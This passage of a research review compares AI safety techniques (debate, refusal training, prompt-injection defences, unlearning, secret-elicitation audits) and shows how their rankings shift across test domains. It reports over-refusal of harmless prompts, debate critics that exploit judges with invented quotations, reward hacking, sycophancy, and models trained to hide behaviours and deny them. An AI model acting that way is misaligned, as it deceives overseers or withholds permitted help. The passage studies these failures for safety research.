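Part of that delay could arise because the model learned everything more slowly, including how to cheat. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter in debate training for stability, and only half of each batch trained the solver. A run with the judge alone at the same slow pace would show how much of the delay comes from slower learning.

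The critic also had to be trained, since debate with a fixed critic did no better than the judge alone in preliminary experiments. By contrast, in the tests without training, Elasky and colleagues found that one opening verdict from an untrained critic gave nearly all of debate's benefit. A fixed critic may be enough when the solutions are fixed, but not when the solver keeps adapting.

### Why a similar experiment went differently

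Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also used debate to train a model on maths with a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy rose there too, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections, so the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, because this kind of training depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same problem. The judge only has to accept correct solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but they still receive three times as much reward on average as wrong ones.

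The experiments show that debate can improve the solver, but their results for the judge conflict. The experiments differ in several ways, and researchers have varied only some of these factors separately.

| Difference | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Tested separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | Hard, with room to improve | Easier, largely mastered at the start | No |
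| Model in training | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B, with its reasoning cut short | No |
| Length of critiques | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | Yes, on the hard problems |
| Strength of judge | Standard and weakened | Weak and strong | Yes, in both |
| Last word | Critic, or solver in a longer version | Critic | Partly |

The limit on critique length has the best evidence. When the Google DeepMind team left it out, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post about the experiment that accuracy then collapsed. Long critiques can therefore ruin the judge's accuracy on hard problems too. But they don't explain everything, because accuracy in the other experiment kept rising despite the spurious objections.

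A weaker judge also makes exploitation worse. When Kenton and colleagues stopped their judge from reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than 50 words, debate protected it much less, and the critic learned to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the standard judge's level, though the reply had made no difference with the standard judge. In Wells and colleagues' experiments, both judges deteriorated, but the stronger one did so more slowly.

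Kenton and colleagues favour problem difficulty as the explanation. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of the problems they used, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. When nearly all solutions are correct, a critic has few errors to find and may bluff instead. This explanation is plausible, but neither team varied the difficulty while keeping the models, judge and length limit the same. The conflicting results are therefore not yet evidence that harder problems favour debate.

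### A different baseline and a different score

In both training experiments, the single model chose its own answer, which makes the baseline closer to open consultancy than to consultancy with assigned roles. These results therefore also don't show that debate's lead over consultancy extends to training.

The training experiments also use a different score, mainly counting how often the solver is right rather than how often the judge is. Wells and colleagues show that solver accuracy and judge accuracy can move in opposite directions.

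Which of the two matters depends on what debate is for. Brown-Cohen and Kenton would discard the critic after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence attorney, and accept that it may lie as long as the solver's answers get better. They are less comfortable with the word limit, which may also keep the critic from explaining a subtle error. A critic that lies is a bigger problem for someone who uses debate to find out whether a particular answer is true, because they have only the judge's verdict to rely on.

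## Which kind of refusal training looks best, and on which prompts?

Many safety tests contain only harmful requests or only harmless ones, so the choice of prompts can determine which kind of refusal training scores better.

### Four ways to teach refusal

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on harmful requests paired with refusals. Engineers usually mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers, because a model trained only on refusals may start refusing everything.

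Preference training takes pairs of replies to the same harmful request, one a refusal and one a harmful answer, and uses an objective such as DPO or ORPO to train the model to favor the refusal.

A third approach trains the model to reason about whether a request is safe before it replies. The reasoning in the training examples can come from a larger model, as in SafeChain, or from the model itself. *THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to refuse before each harmful request, discards unsafe replies with a separate filter, and trains the model on its own remaining replies without the instruction. OpenAI's deliberative alignment gives a model the written safety policy while it produces the examples but leaves the policy out of the training prompts.

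Safe completion is meant for dual-use requests, which can serve good or bad ends. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a question about igniting fireworks, which someone might ask to plan a display or to build explosives. A refusal-trained model judges the intent and then answers in full or not at all. Safe completion also allows general guidance without the dangerous details.

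Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the training works. The model first learns from examples of full answers, high-level answers and refusals that offer alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and gives the reward

r = h × s

Suppose a dangerous full answer has helpfulness h = 1 and safety s = 0, a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives has h = 0.5 and s = 1. The rewards (h × s) are 0, 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours the refusal with alternatives. But an answer that breaks the policy only mildly, with h = 0.9 and s = 0.6, would get a slightly higher reward of 0.54.

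### The same model with two kinds of safety training

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in the type of safety training. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each. A language model sorted the prompts by apparent intent, checked each answer against OpenAI's content policy, and rated the safe answers for helpfulness from 1 to 4. The table gives the effect of safe completion compared with refusal training.

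| Intent | Safety | Helpfulness of safe answers | Severity of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Small gain | Fewer moderate, more low or negligible |
| Dual-use | Better | Small gain | Fewer moderate, more low or negligible |
| Malicious | About the same | Gain of more than 1 point | Fewer high, more low |

The ranking of the two methods doesn't reverse between the three kinds of prompt, on either safety or helpfulness. Safe completion's safety advantage shrinks to about zero on benign and malicious prompts, which is compression. When Yuan and colleagues also split the prompts into four topics, the refusal-trained version was slightly safer on malicious prompts about illicit activity. They call the difference small and think safe completion's extra failures there are probably less severe, which fits a reward that tolerates mild violations. This is only a nominal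 flip, because one small reversal among twelve combinations of topic and intent could easily be noise.

The large helpfulness gain on malicious prompts comes partly from how helpfulness is scored. A bare refusal scores 1, and a reply that offers only safety advice scores 2. A model could therefore gain a point by adding safety advice to its refusals, without helping any more with the request itself. Someone who just wants malicious requests refused would have little reason to prefer that model.

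The definition of a safe answer may also favour safe completion. OpenAI had changed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow some high-level answers where the old policy required a refusal. Under the old policy, some of the same answers would count as failures.

Human ratings make this less of a concern, because the raters did not see the policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they judged 90% of the safe-completion answers and 87% of the refusal-training answers to be safe. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-training answer more helpful in 30%. Safe completion also reduced the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third. However, a rater without specialist knowledge might not recognise a dangerous technical detail.

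The safety gain on dual-use prompts did not extend to biology. On 620 prompts about biological risks, the two versions were equally safe, although safe completion was about 0.5 points more helpful. Yuan and colleagues note that most high-risk biology questions are dual-use, so the safety gain varies by subject even among dual-use prompts.

### What the comparison of o3 and GPT-5 adds

Yuan and colleagues also compared two released models: o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training. GPT-5 Thinking was safer by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and by 10 on malicious ones. Of its unsafe answers to biology prompts, 14.7% were rated as moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

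These models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. In the controlled experiment, safe completion barely changed safety on malicious prompts, so something else probably caused much of the 10-point gain between these models on such prompts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe completion works especially well in stronger models. That could also explain the larger gain, but testing it would require a controlled pair of stronger models.

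### Three training methods in three model families

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared SFT, SFT with safety reasoning, and ORPO on three base models. The test prompts were 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, 420 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, and 250 harmless prompts from XSTest that superficially resemble harmful ones. The first two score columns give the percentage of unsafe answers and the last gives the percentage of refusals, so lower is better in every score column.

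| Base model | Training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | SFT with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
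| Qwen3-8B | SFT with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

Plain SFT did worse than ORPO in all nine comparisons and worse than SFT with reasoning in eight. The choice between ORPO and SFT with reasoning is harder. On Gemma, ORPO gave far fewer unsafe answers but refused almost a third of the harmless prompts, while SFT with reasoning refused almost none, so the ranking flips depending on whether the test measures unsafe answers or refusals of harmless prompts. The smaller of the two Gail-Simon sums is over 100, and it would still be about 16 if scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 5 points.

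Harmless prompts don't clearly reverse the order on either of the other two base models. On Llama, ORPO did better on all three tests. On Qwen, the reasoning model led by 8 points on harmless prompts, but the smaller sum is about 4.0, just below the three-domain threshold of about 4.2.

ORPO's training data may also explain some of its refusals. The two SFT methods were trained on 20,000 prompts, 16,000 of them harmless. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used the safety data to build a separate set of 11,179 prompts for it. Training on fewer harmless prompts could make any method refuse more.

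Nguyen and colleagues also looked inside the models for three desirable properties: refusal does not depend on a few fragile components, strengthening it does not damage other abilities, and small, local edits can correct it. They conclude that no method had all three.

Part of this pattern comes from the base model. When the researchers strengthened the internal signal associated with refusal, accuracy on a general knowledge test collapsed in Llama but stayed stable in Gemma, regardless of which of the three kinds of training the model had received. The researchers count ORPO's over-refusal as a failure to keep safety separate from other abilities, but their definition uses a different test. The results show weaknesses in three methods but don't establish that the properties are incompatible.

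### Prompt sets that reward refusal

The experiments by Lee and colleagues show an even sharper contrast. On Qwen3 models, they compared several methods, including SafeChain and DirectRefusal, which teaches refusals without reasoning. Their safety score is the unweighted average of three tests with harmful prompts and one with harmless prompts, so harmful prompts make up three quarters of it. The last column below instead gives the two kinds of prompt equal weight. All figures are percentages of wrong responses, so lower is better.

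| Parameters | Method | Harmful prompts, three tests | Harmless prompts | Published average | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | DirectRefusal | 30.7 | 83.6 | 43.9 | 57.1 |
| 0.6 billion | SafeChain | 60.4 | 0.0 | 45.3 | 30.2 |
| 1.7 billion | DirectRefusal | 26.7 | 61.6 | 35.4 | 44.1 |
| 1.7 billion | SafeChain | 49.6 | 1.6 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 4 billion | DirectRefusal | 24.2 | 32.0 | 26.1 | 28.1 |
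| 4 billion | SafeChain | 41.5 | 2.0 | 31.6 | 21.8 |

DirectRefusal scores higher than SafeChain on the published average at every model size, but SafeChain scores higher at every size when harmful and harmless prompts are weighted equally. The smallest DirectRefusal model refused more than four out of five harmless prompts and still had the higher published average. The differences on harmful and harmless prompts are too large to be due to chance, but the training data and settings also differed, so reasoning may not be the only cause.

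Changing the weights does not change every ranking. At the two smaller model sizes, THINKSAFE beats both other methods under either weighting. At 0.6 billion parameters, THINKSAFE answered more harmful prompts than DirectRefusal (37.4% against 30.7%) but refused only 6.4% of the harmless ones.

The two kinds of error also vary separately across released models. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights. On OR-Bench, a test of borderline prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts and complied unsafely with 0.3% of harmful ones. A small DeepSeek model refused only 0.3% of harmless prompts but complied unsafely with 29.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1%, while Airavata, a model for Indian languages, did badly on both, with 40.7% and 11.7%.

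Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about its response to harmful prompts. That conclusion is too strong for so few models, since the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. When they changed the judge, over-refusal scores were stable, but harmful-compliance scores varied a lot.

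### Matched requests with different intents

A test can also mislead if its harmless and harmful prompts differ in subject or difficulty. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 115 sets of prompts to avoid this. Each set has a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of the same task, plus four rewordings of the dual-use version. A model counts as safe on a set only if its answers to all three versions are safe.

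Even under this stricter rule, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. The paper therefore also reports utility, which is helpfulness multiplied by safety, with unsafe answers scoring zero. A model that always refused would come last on that measure. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety across individual prompts, but their average utility was 0.56 and 0.37, respectively.

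GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility of the 20 models, but this is weak evidence for safe completion. The utility measure is almost the same formula as the safe-completion reward, so the test scores the model on something close to its training objective. GPT-5.4 also wrote the prompts, and the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, tied for second. The models differ in many other ways too, so the ranking can't show how much safety training contributed.

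High-level answers, one of the kinds of reply that safe completion teaches, may be no safer than direct answers. On dual-use prompts, graders marked 58% of high-level answers unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers and 19% of replies in which the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. These rates suggest that leaving out step-by-step instructions is not enough to make an answer safe. They don't prove that the high-level style causes the harm, because models may choose it for riskier prompts.

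When a model answered five wordings of the same dual-use request, all five answers were safe in 53% of cases, all five were unsafe in 21%, and the results were mixed in 25%. A comparison that uses only one wording of each request can therefore depend partly on which wording the researchers chose. The grader also adds uncertainty. On dual-use prompts, its severity ratings differed from human ratings by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while human raters differed from one another by 0.56.

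### From chat to agents

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal training suits harmful text but not harmful actions by AI agents, which can send messages, move money and delete files. Instructions for a crime are harmful whoever reads them, so a model can learn to recognise such text. Whether deleting a file is harmful depends on whether the user authorised it, and Li and Zhao argue that the model's input doesn't include this information. They would rather have software outside the model limit its permissions.

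The argument is strongest when nobody has told the model what it may do. But users and developers often state limits in their instructions, and training could teach a model to follow those limits. External controls may still be more reliable, but that doesn't mean training can't help.

Li and Zhao also claim that safety training can make an agent less safe. Their evidence comes mainly from their earlier experiment. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) tested training that teaches models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Ordinary refusal training instead teaches a model to decline harmful requests from its user.

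The experiment used 97 harmless tasks with tools and a separate set of 350 prompts, of which 289 were attacks. The defence StruQ marks the boundary between instructions and other text, and SecAlign uses preference training. Results are percentages.

| Model | Defence | Valid first step | Tasks completed | Attacks refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 | 82.7 | 0.0 |
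| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 | 37.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 | 26.7 | 24.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 | 12.8 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 54.5 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.1 |

The loss of ability is the stronger result. Both defences made the models fail at the first step of many harmless tasks, before they had read any outside material. But the completion and time-out rates add up to 100% for every model, so "completed" may mean only that the agent stopped within the ten-step limit.

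The evidence that the agents became less safe is weaker. On Llama, the defences reduced the share of attacks refused by 45 and 56 points. But Li and Zhao designed the set partly to include attacks that the undefended model refuses and the defended model carries out. The set can show that these failures exist, but it exaggerates how common they are. On Mistral, StruQ refused slightly more attacks than the undefended model, but the difference could be due to chance.

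A third defence, Meta SecAlign, reduced ability much less. Its completion rate was 85.6%, 1 point below undefended Llama-3-8B, although it is based on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. It refused 68.0% of attacks, compared with 79.6% for its base model.

*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* makes the earlier paper's findings sound more dramatic in two places. It contrasts an undefended model that refuses a destructive request with a defended one that complies with such attacks 78% of the time. The earlier paper gives 78% for StruQ on one category of attack, but the undefended model also complied in 22% of cases. The later paper also says that time-outs rose from 13% to as much as 99%, but the 13% is for Llama and the 99% is for Mistral, which already timed out on 49.5% of tasks without a defence.

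The choice of measure also reverses the ranking of the two defences. On the same 97 tasks, SecAlign produced a valid first step more often than StruQ, but StruQ completed more tasks. Both differences are statistically significant on both base models. Neither paper compares ordinary refusal training with safe completion in agents, so we don't know whether their ranking in chat also holds in agents.

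### Training that changes refusal as a side effect

Training for another purpose can also change how a model responds to harmful requests. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied seven methods that train a model to behave consistently across different samples or wordings. They first trained models to misbehave in four ways, then measured whether each method made the misbehaviour less common.

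| Misbehaviour | Runs in which it became less common |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training on bad advice) | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 63% |
| Reliance on misleading patterns in the data | 50% |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's wrong answer) | 25% |

Which method looks better depends on which misbehaviour researchers measure. Activation consistency training, which makes a model's internal activations similar across wordings, reduced reward hacking by 55 percentage points but increased sycophancy by 19. Diverse decoding, which generates candidate answers in several ways and trains on the best, reduced reward hacking by 28 points and sycophancy by 2. If results varied between runs by similar amounts for both methods, the difference between the methods on each behaviour would be more than three standard errors, large enough to support a change in ranking.

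Activation consistency training may have greatly reduced reward hacking partly because it left the models less able to exploit loopholes. After this training, the models averaged 28% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Models trained on selected or revised answers averaged about 52%.

Africa and Mani also measured responses to harmful requests with StrongREJECT. The main text and a figure caption treat the score as a measure of harmful compliance, so lower is safer, although one passage in an appendix describes higher scores as safer. The average rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after consistency training, and the score got worse in 489 of 494 runs. A method can therefore reduce reward hacking or emergent misalignment and still make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

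## Do other safety techniques change places too?

The test domain also changes which technique ranks higher in three other areas of safety research: steering a model's behaviour, removing knowledge from it and finding behaviour that it hides. Each area has at least one reversal larger than noise. In a fourth area, training a strong model on a weaker model's labels, the best-known study reports a different best method for each domain but doesn't show that any two methods change order.

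### Learning from a weaker supervisor

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studied what happens when a model learns from a supervisor that is often wrong. The team trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels. The strong model usually became more accurate than its supervisor, which they called weak-to-strong generalization.

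Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the strong model achieves:

share recovered = (strong model − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

All three quantities are accuracies, and the ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the strong model scores 72% and the ceiling is 80%, the share recovered is 12/20, or 60%.

Burns and colleagues tested GPT-4-family models in three domains: 22 yes-or-no language tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. With plain training on the weak labels, the largest models often recovered more than half of the gap on language tasks. The share was usually about 10% on reward modelling, and on chess it ranged from almost zero with the weakest supervisors to over 40% when the two models were close in size.

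They then tried to improve on plain training. One method, the confidence loss, lets the strong model overrule its supervisor. Training minimises

(1 − α) D(s, w) + α D(s, r)

where s is the strong model's prediction, w is the supervisor's label, r is s rounded to yes (1) or no (0), and D is cross-entropy, a standard penalty for predictions far from their target. The weight α rises to 0.75 for the largest models. If the supervisor's label is 0 and the strong model leans towards 1, the combined target is then 0.75, so training favours the strong model's own answer. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest model, this raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than plain training.

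On chess, the best method was bootstrapping, in which each model labels examples for a slightly larger one. On reward modelling, the best method was extra training on the text of the answers, without using data on which ones people preferred. That training raised the share recovered by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Burns and colleagues didn't run every method in every domain, so having a different winner in each of the three domains doesn't show that the methods change places. The confidence loss, for example, rounds predictions so that half of each batch counts as yes, which doesn't carry over easily to chess, where the model has to write a move. Bootstrapping is the only one of the three methods with reported results in all three domains. Its advantage over plain training was clear on chess, small on language tasks and absent on reward modelling, so the gap narrowed but didn't reverse. The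 results outside chess are preliminary and come without figures. Bootstrapping also used more data than plain training, because each step used a fresh set of 50,000 puzzles.

Part of the confidence loss's advantage comes from how long training lasts, because strong models begin to copy their supervisor's mistakes if trained too long. When Burns and colleagues used the correct answers to decide when to stop, plain training gained about 15 points on language tasks with large gaps between the models, while the confidence loss gained only about 5. Stopping at the best point would therefore cut the confidence loss's lead on these tasks by about 10 points.

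*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about overlong training by deriving theoretical bounds on the strong model's error. The bounds imply that the strong model should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long, and that the supervisor should be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence should match how often it is right. The paper's experiments support these bounds but don't repeat the comparison of methods across language tasks, chess and reward modelling.

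### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same methods are good at both detecting a concept in a text and making a model write about it. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion parameters.

Several of the methods work with activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. A linear probe learns a direction in these numbers that separates texts containing the concept from other texts. DiffMean uses the difference between the two groups' average activations as its direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns, without labelled examples, to break activations down into many features, which a language model then describes in words. Researchers can steer a model with any of these methods by adding the direction to its activations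 as it generates text. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction for both detecting the concept and steering the model.

The detection score is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The steering score is the harmonic mean of three ratings from 0 to 2, which a language model gives each answer for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The last column shows how often a method steered better than the SAE, with ties counted as half a win.

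| Method | Detection | Steering | Steering wins against the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| DiffMean | 0.942 | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 | – |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Nine methods were tested on both detection and steering, and 14 of their 36 pairs change order between the two tasks, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.22. The reversal between the linear probe and the SAE is a ranking flip. In all four layers, the probe is much better at detection and worse at steering. Its 43.0% win rate in steering comes from 2,000 concepts, so the standard error is at most 1.1 points. That gives a Gail-Simon sum for steering of about 39, well above the threshold of about 9 after a Bonferroni correction for 36 pairs. The probe's lead in detection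 is at least 11 standard errors. Both methods steer poorly, though, scoring below 0.2 out of 2.

Choosing the SAE's feature with labelled examples raised its detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered its steering score. The win rate of 48.8% is only about one standard error below 50%, so the change in ranking could be due to chance. The result still shows that detection can improve greatly without any improvement in steering.

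Prompting had by far the best steering score and came fourth in detection, 0.013 behind DiffMean. It beat DiffMean in one of the four layers, so the averages alone don't establish that DiffMean is the better detector, and this too is a nominal flip. A developer would lose very little detection performance by using prompting for both jobs, but would lose most of the steering performance by using the best detector for both.

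The ranking of methods changed much less when Wu and colleagues altered only the detection test. It stayed broadly the same when they reduced the share of texts containing the concept from 50% to about 1%, which is closer to its frequency in ordinary text.

The SAE's poor steering score is in dispute. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs come close to LoRA fine-tuning on this benchmark when a supervised procedure selects and labels the features. LoRA scored 0.615 in the original study, so this would be a large improvement from using the SAE differently on the same steering task. If the result holds up, the SAE's steering lead over the linear probe would be even wider.

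### Forgetting with and without a privacy score

Unlearning tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, such as private records or dangerous instructions. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. The researchers first trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the full set, then used each method to make it forget a tenth of the material.

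GradDiff raises the model's error on the material it should forget and lowers its error on the rest. NPO keeps only the part of DPO's loss that lowers the probability of rejected answers. SimNPO changes NPO much as SimPO changes DPO, by dropping the reference model and adjusting for length. RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the material it should forget.

Each model received three scores between 0 and 1. Forgetting is higher when less of the material can be recovered. Utility measures how well the model answers other questions and how fluent it is. Privacy measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the material, using membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a text was in the training data. Dorna and colleagues took the harmonic mean of the scores, once with privacy and once without.

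| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined with privacy | Combined without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Model that never saw the material | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

Removing privacy from the score moves GradDiff from last of the eight methods to first and SimNPO from first to sixth. Of the 25 pairs of methods that aren't tied, 19 change order. Both rankings use the same trained models, so the scoring rule alone causes the change.

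A single very low score sharply lowers a harmonic mean. Without privacy, GradDiff gets 2 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.79) = 0.87. With privacy, it gets 3 / (1/0.97 + 1/0.003 + 1/0.79) = 0.009, because its privacy score is only 0.003. Dorna and colleagues give no error bars, but GradDiff would need a privacy score of about 0.30, a hundred times its actual one, to match SimNPO, so the reversal between these two trained models is a flip. The reversal between SimNPO and RMU is only nominal, since they differ by 0.01 with privacy and 0.04 without.

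The last row of the table is a good reason to distrust the ranking without privacy. Unlearning tries to imitate a model that never saw the material, yet such a model scores 0.47 and would rank below six of the eight methods. (The paper lists 0.58 for this model in both rankings, but the model's forgetting and utility scores give 0.47.) Its forgetting score is only 0.31 because a model can partly guess the answers without having seen the material. GradDiff's forgetting score of 0.97 therefore means it suppressed the material far more than a model that never saw it would, which itself reveals that something was removed.

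The ranking that includes privacy has weaknesses too. Dorna and colleagues tuned every method for forgetting and utility but not privacy, because measuring privacy requires a model trained without the material, which a developer would not normally have. Tuning for privacy as well might have stopped GradDiff earlier and improved its score. They also tested how robust 12 unlearning metrics are to compressing the model or retraining it on the forgotten material. The four attacks used to compute the privacy score were the least robust.

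The software also supports the benchmarks MUSE, which uses news articles and books, and WMDP, which covers hazardous knowledge. But Dorna and colleagues ranked the eight methods only on TOFU. Their results show that methods change places when the scoring rule changes, but not whether the order holds across subjects.

### Getting a model to reveal a secret

An auditor looks for knowledge or behaviour that a model conceals. To compare auditing tools, researchers train a secret into a model and measure how often each tool helps an auditor uncover it. These models are the test items, so how researchers trained them is part of the test domain.

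Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained three kinds of model for *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). One gives hints about a secret word, one follows instructions written in a code, and one tailors its advice to the user's gender. All three deny what they know when asked. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret using one tool at a time.

Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. The most successful was prefilling, which makes the model continue a reply that already begins with words such as "My secret is:". A related tool has the model write the user's next message, where its training in secrecy may not apply. White-box tools examine the model's activations, for example with an SAE or with the logit lens, which converts activations midway through the network into word predictions.

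When the auditor asked directly about the secret, the two black-box tools succeeded more than 90% of the time on the coded instructions and the user's gender, while white-box tools helped less. No tool worked well on the secret word, so the black-box tools' large lead almost disappeared. Cywiński and colleagues think training had suppressed that particular English word, and prefilling worked noticeably better when they asked for the word in another language.

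In an earlier draft of the paper, white-box tools looked much better on the secret word. The training data in that version contained little besides the secret, which left an unrealistically strong trace in the activations. When the researchers mixed in ten times as many unrelated examples, the white-box advantage on direct questions largely disappeared. The secret and the tools were the same, so how researchers train a model to keep a secret can determine whether white-box tools look useful.

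### Four ways to train in a hidden behaviour

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied how they trained their models. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either SFT or KTO, producing 56 models in all.

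An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each tool and made ten guesses per investigation. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of investigations with chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. With that tool, a second model wrote many openings, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the chat format.

That average combines very different results for different training methods. On models trained on documents, the text-completion tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after SFT secrecy training and 82.6% after KTO. Each kind of model had the same number of investigations, so the overall figure implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations. The tool beat chat alone by 46 points on the models trained with documents and SFT. On those trained with conversations and KTO, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 points, about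 half a standard error, which is a clear case of compression. A team that tested only on document-trained models would greatly overrate the tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues also write that tools which helped on easier models often hurt on harder ones. The evidence for white-box tools is weaker than this claim suggests. On average, they scored 6.7 points above chat on models trained with documents and SFT, and 3.5 and 3.8 points below it on the two kinds of KTO-trained model. If the investigations are independent, the smaller Gail-Simon sum is about 2.5, well below the four-domain threshold of 5.43, so this is a nominal flip. On the models trained with conversations and KTO, 9 of the 12 tools scored below chat, but every tool was compared with the same chat result, so a little luck in that result would put many tools below it.

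The evidence for a flip is more convincing across kinds of behaviour than across kinds of training. Petri is an auditing program that holds long test conversations with a model, and in one set-up the agent could read summaries of 50 of them. In 41 of 64 investigations, the agent with summaries discovered that the model gives in to users who are wrong, compared with 17 for chat alone. But it found a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60 for chat alone. The smaller sum is about 21, above the threshold of about 14 for 14 behaviours. The main reservation is that each set of 64 investigations covers only four trained models, so the figures are weaker evidence about other models with the same behaviours.

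The summaries can hurt because the agent relies on them too much. It questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these investigations, it used its questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised with chat alone.

How well a tool works also depends on who uses it. Prefilling worked very well for Cywiński and colleagues, who wrote and tuned the openings themselves. In AuditBench, the agent had to write its own openings and did no better than with chat. It often chose words the model would probably have said anyway. When a second model generated the openings in bulk, success rose to 51.6%. The agent also ignored the simpler text-completion tool in two thirds of the investigations where it was available. Sheshadri and colleagues expect this problem to shrink as agents become more capable, which could change the ranking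 of tools even if the audited models stay the same.

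## Why do rankings change from one domain to another?

When two techniques switch rank between domains, the cause may be the domain itself or something that changed along with it. Researchers can test each possible cause because each implies a different way to make the reversal disappear. The possible causes discussed so far include strict answer formats and distance from the training tasks for preference optimization, and hidden information and the critic-judge gap for debate.

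### The mix of test items

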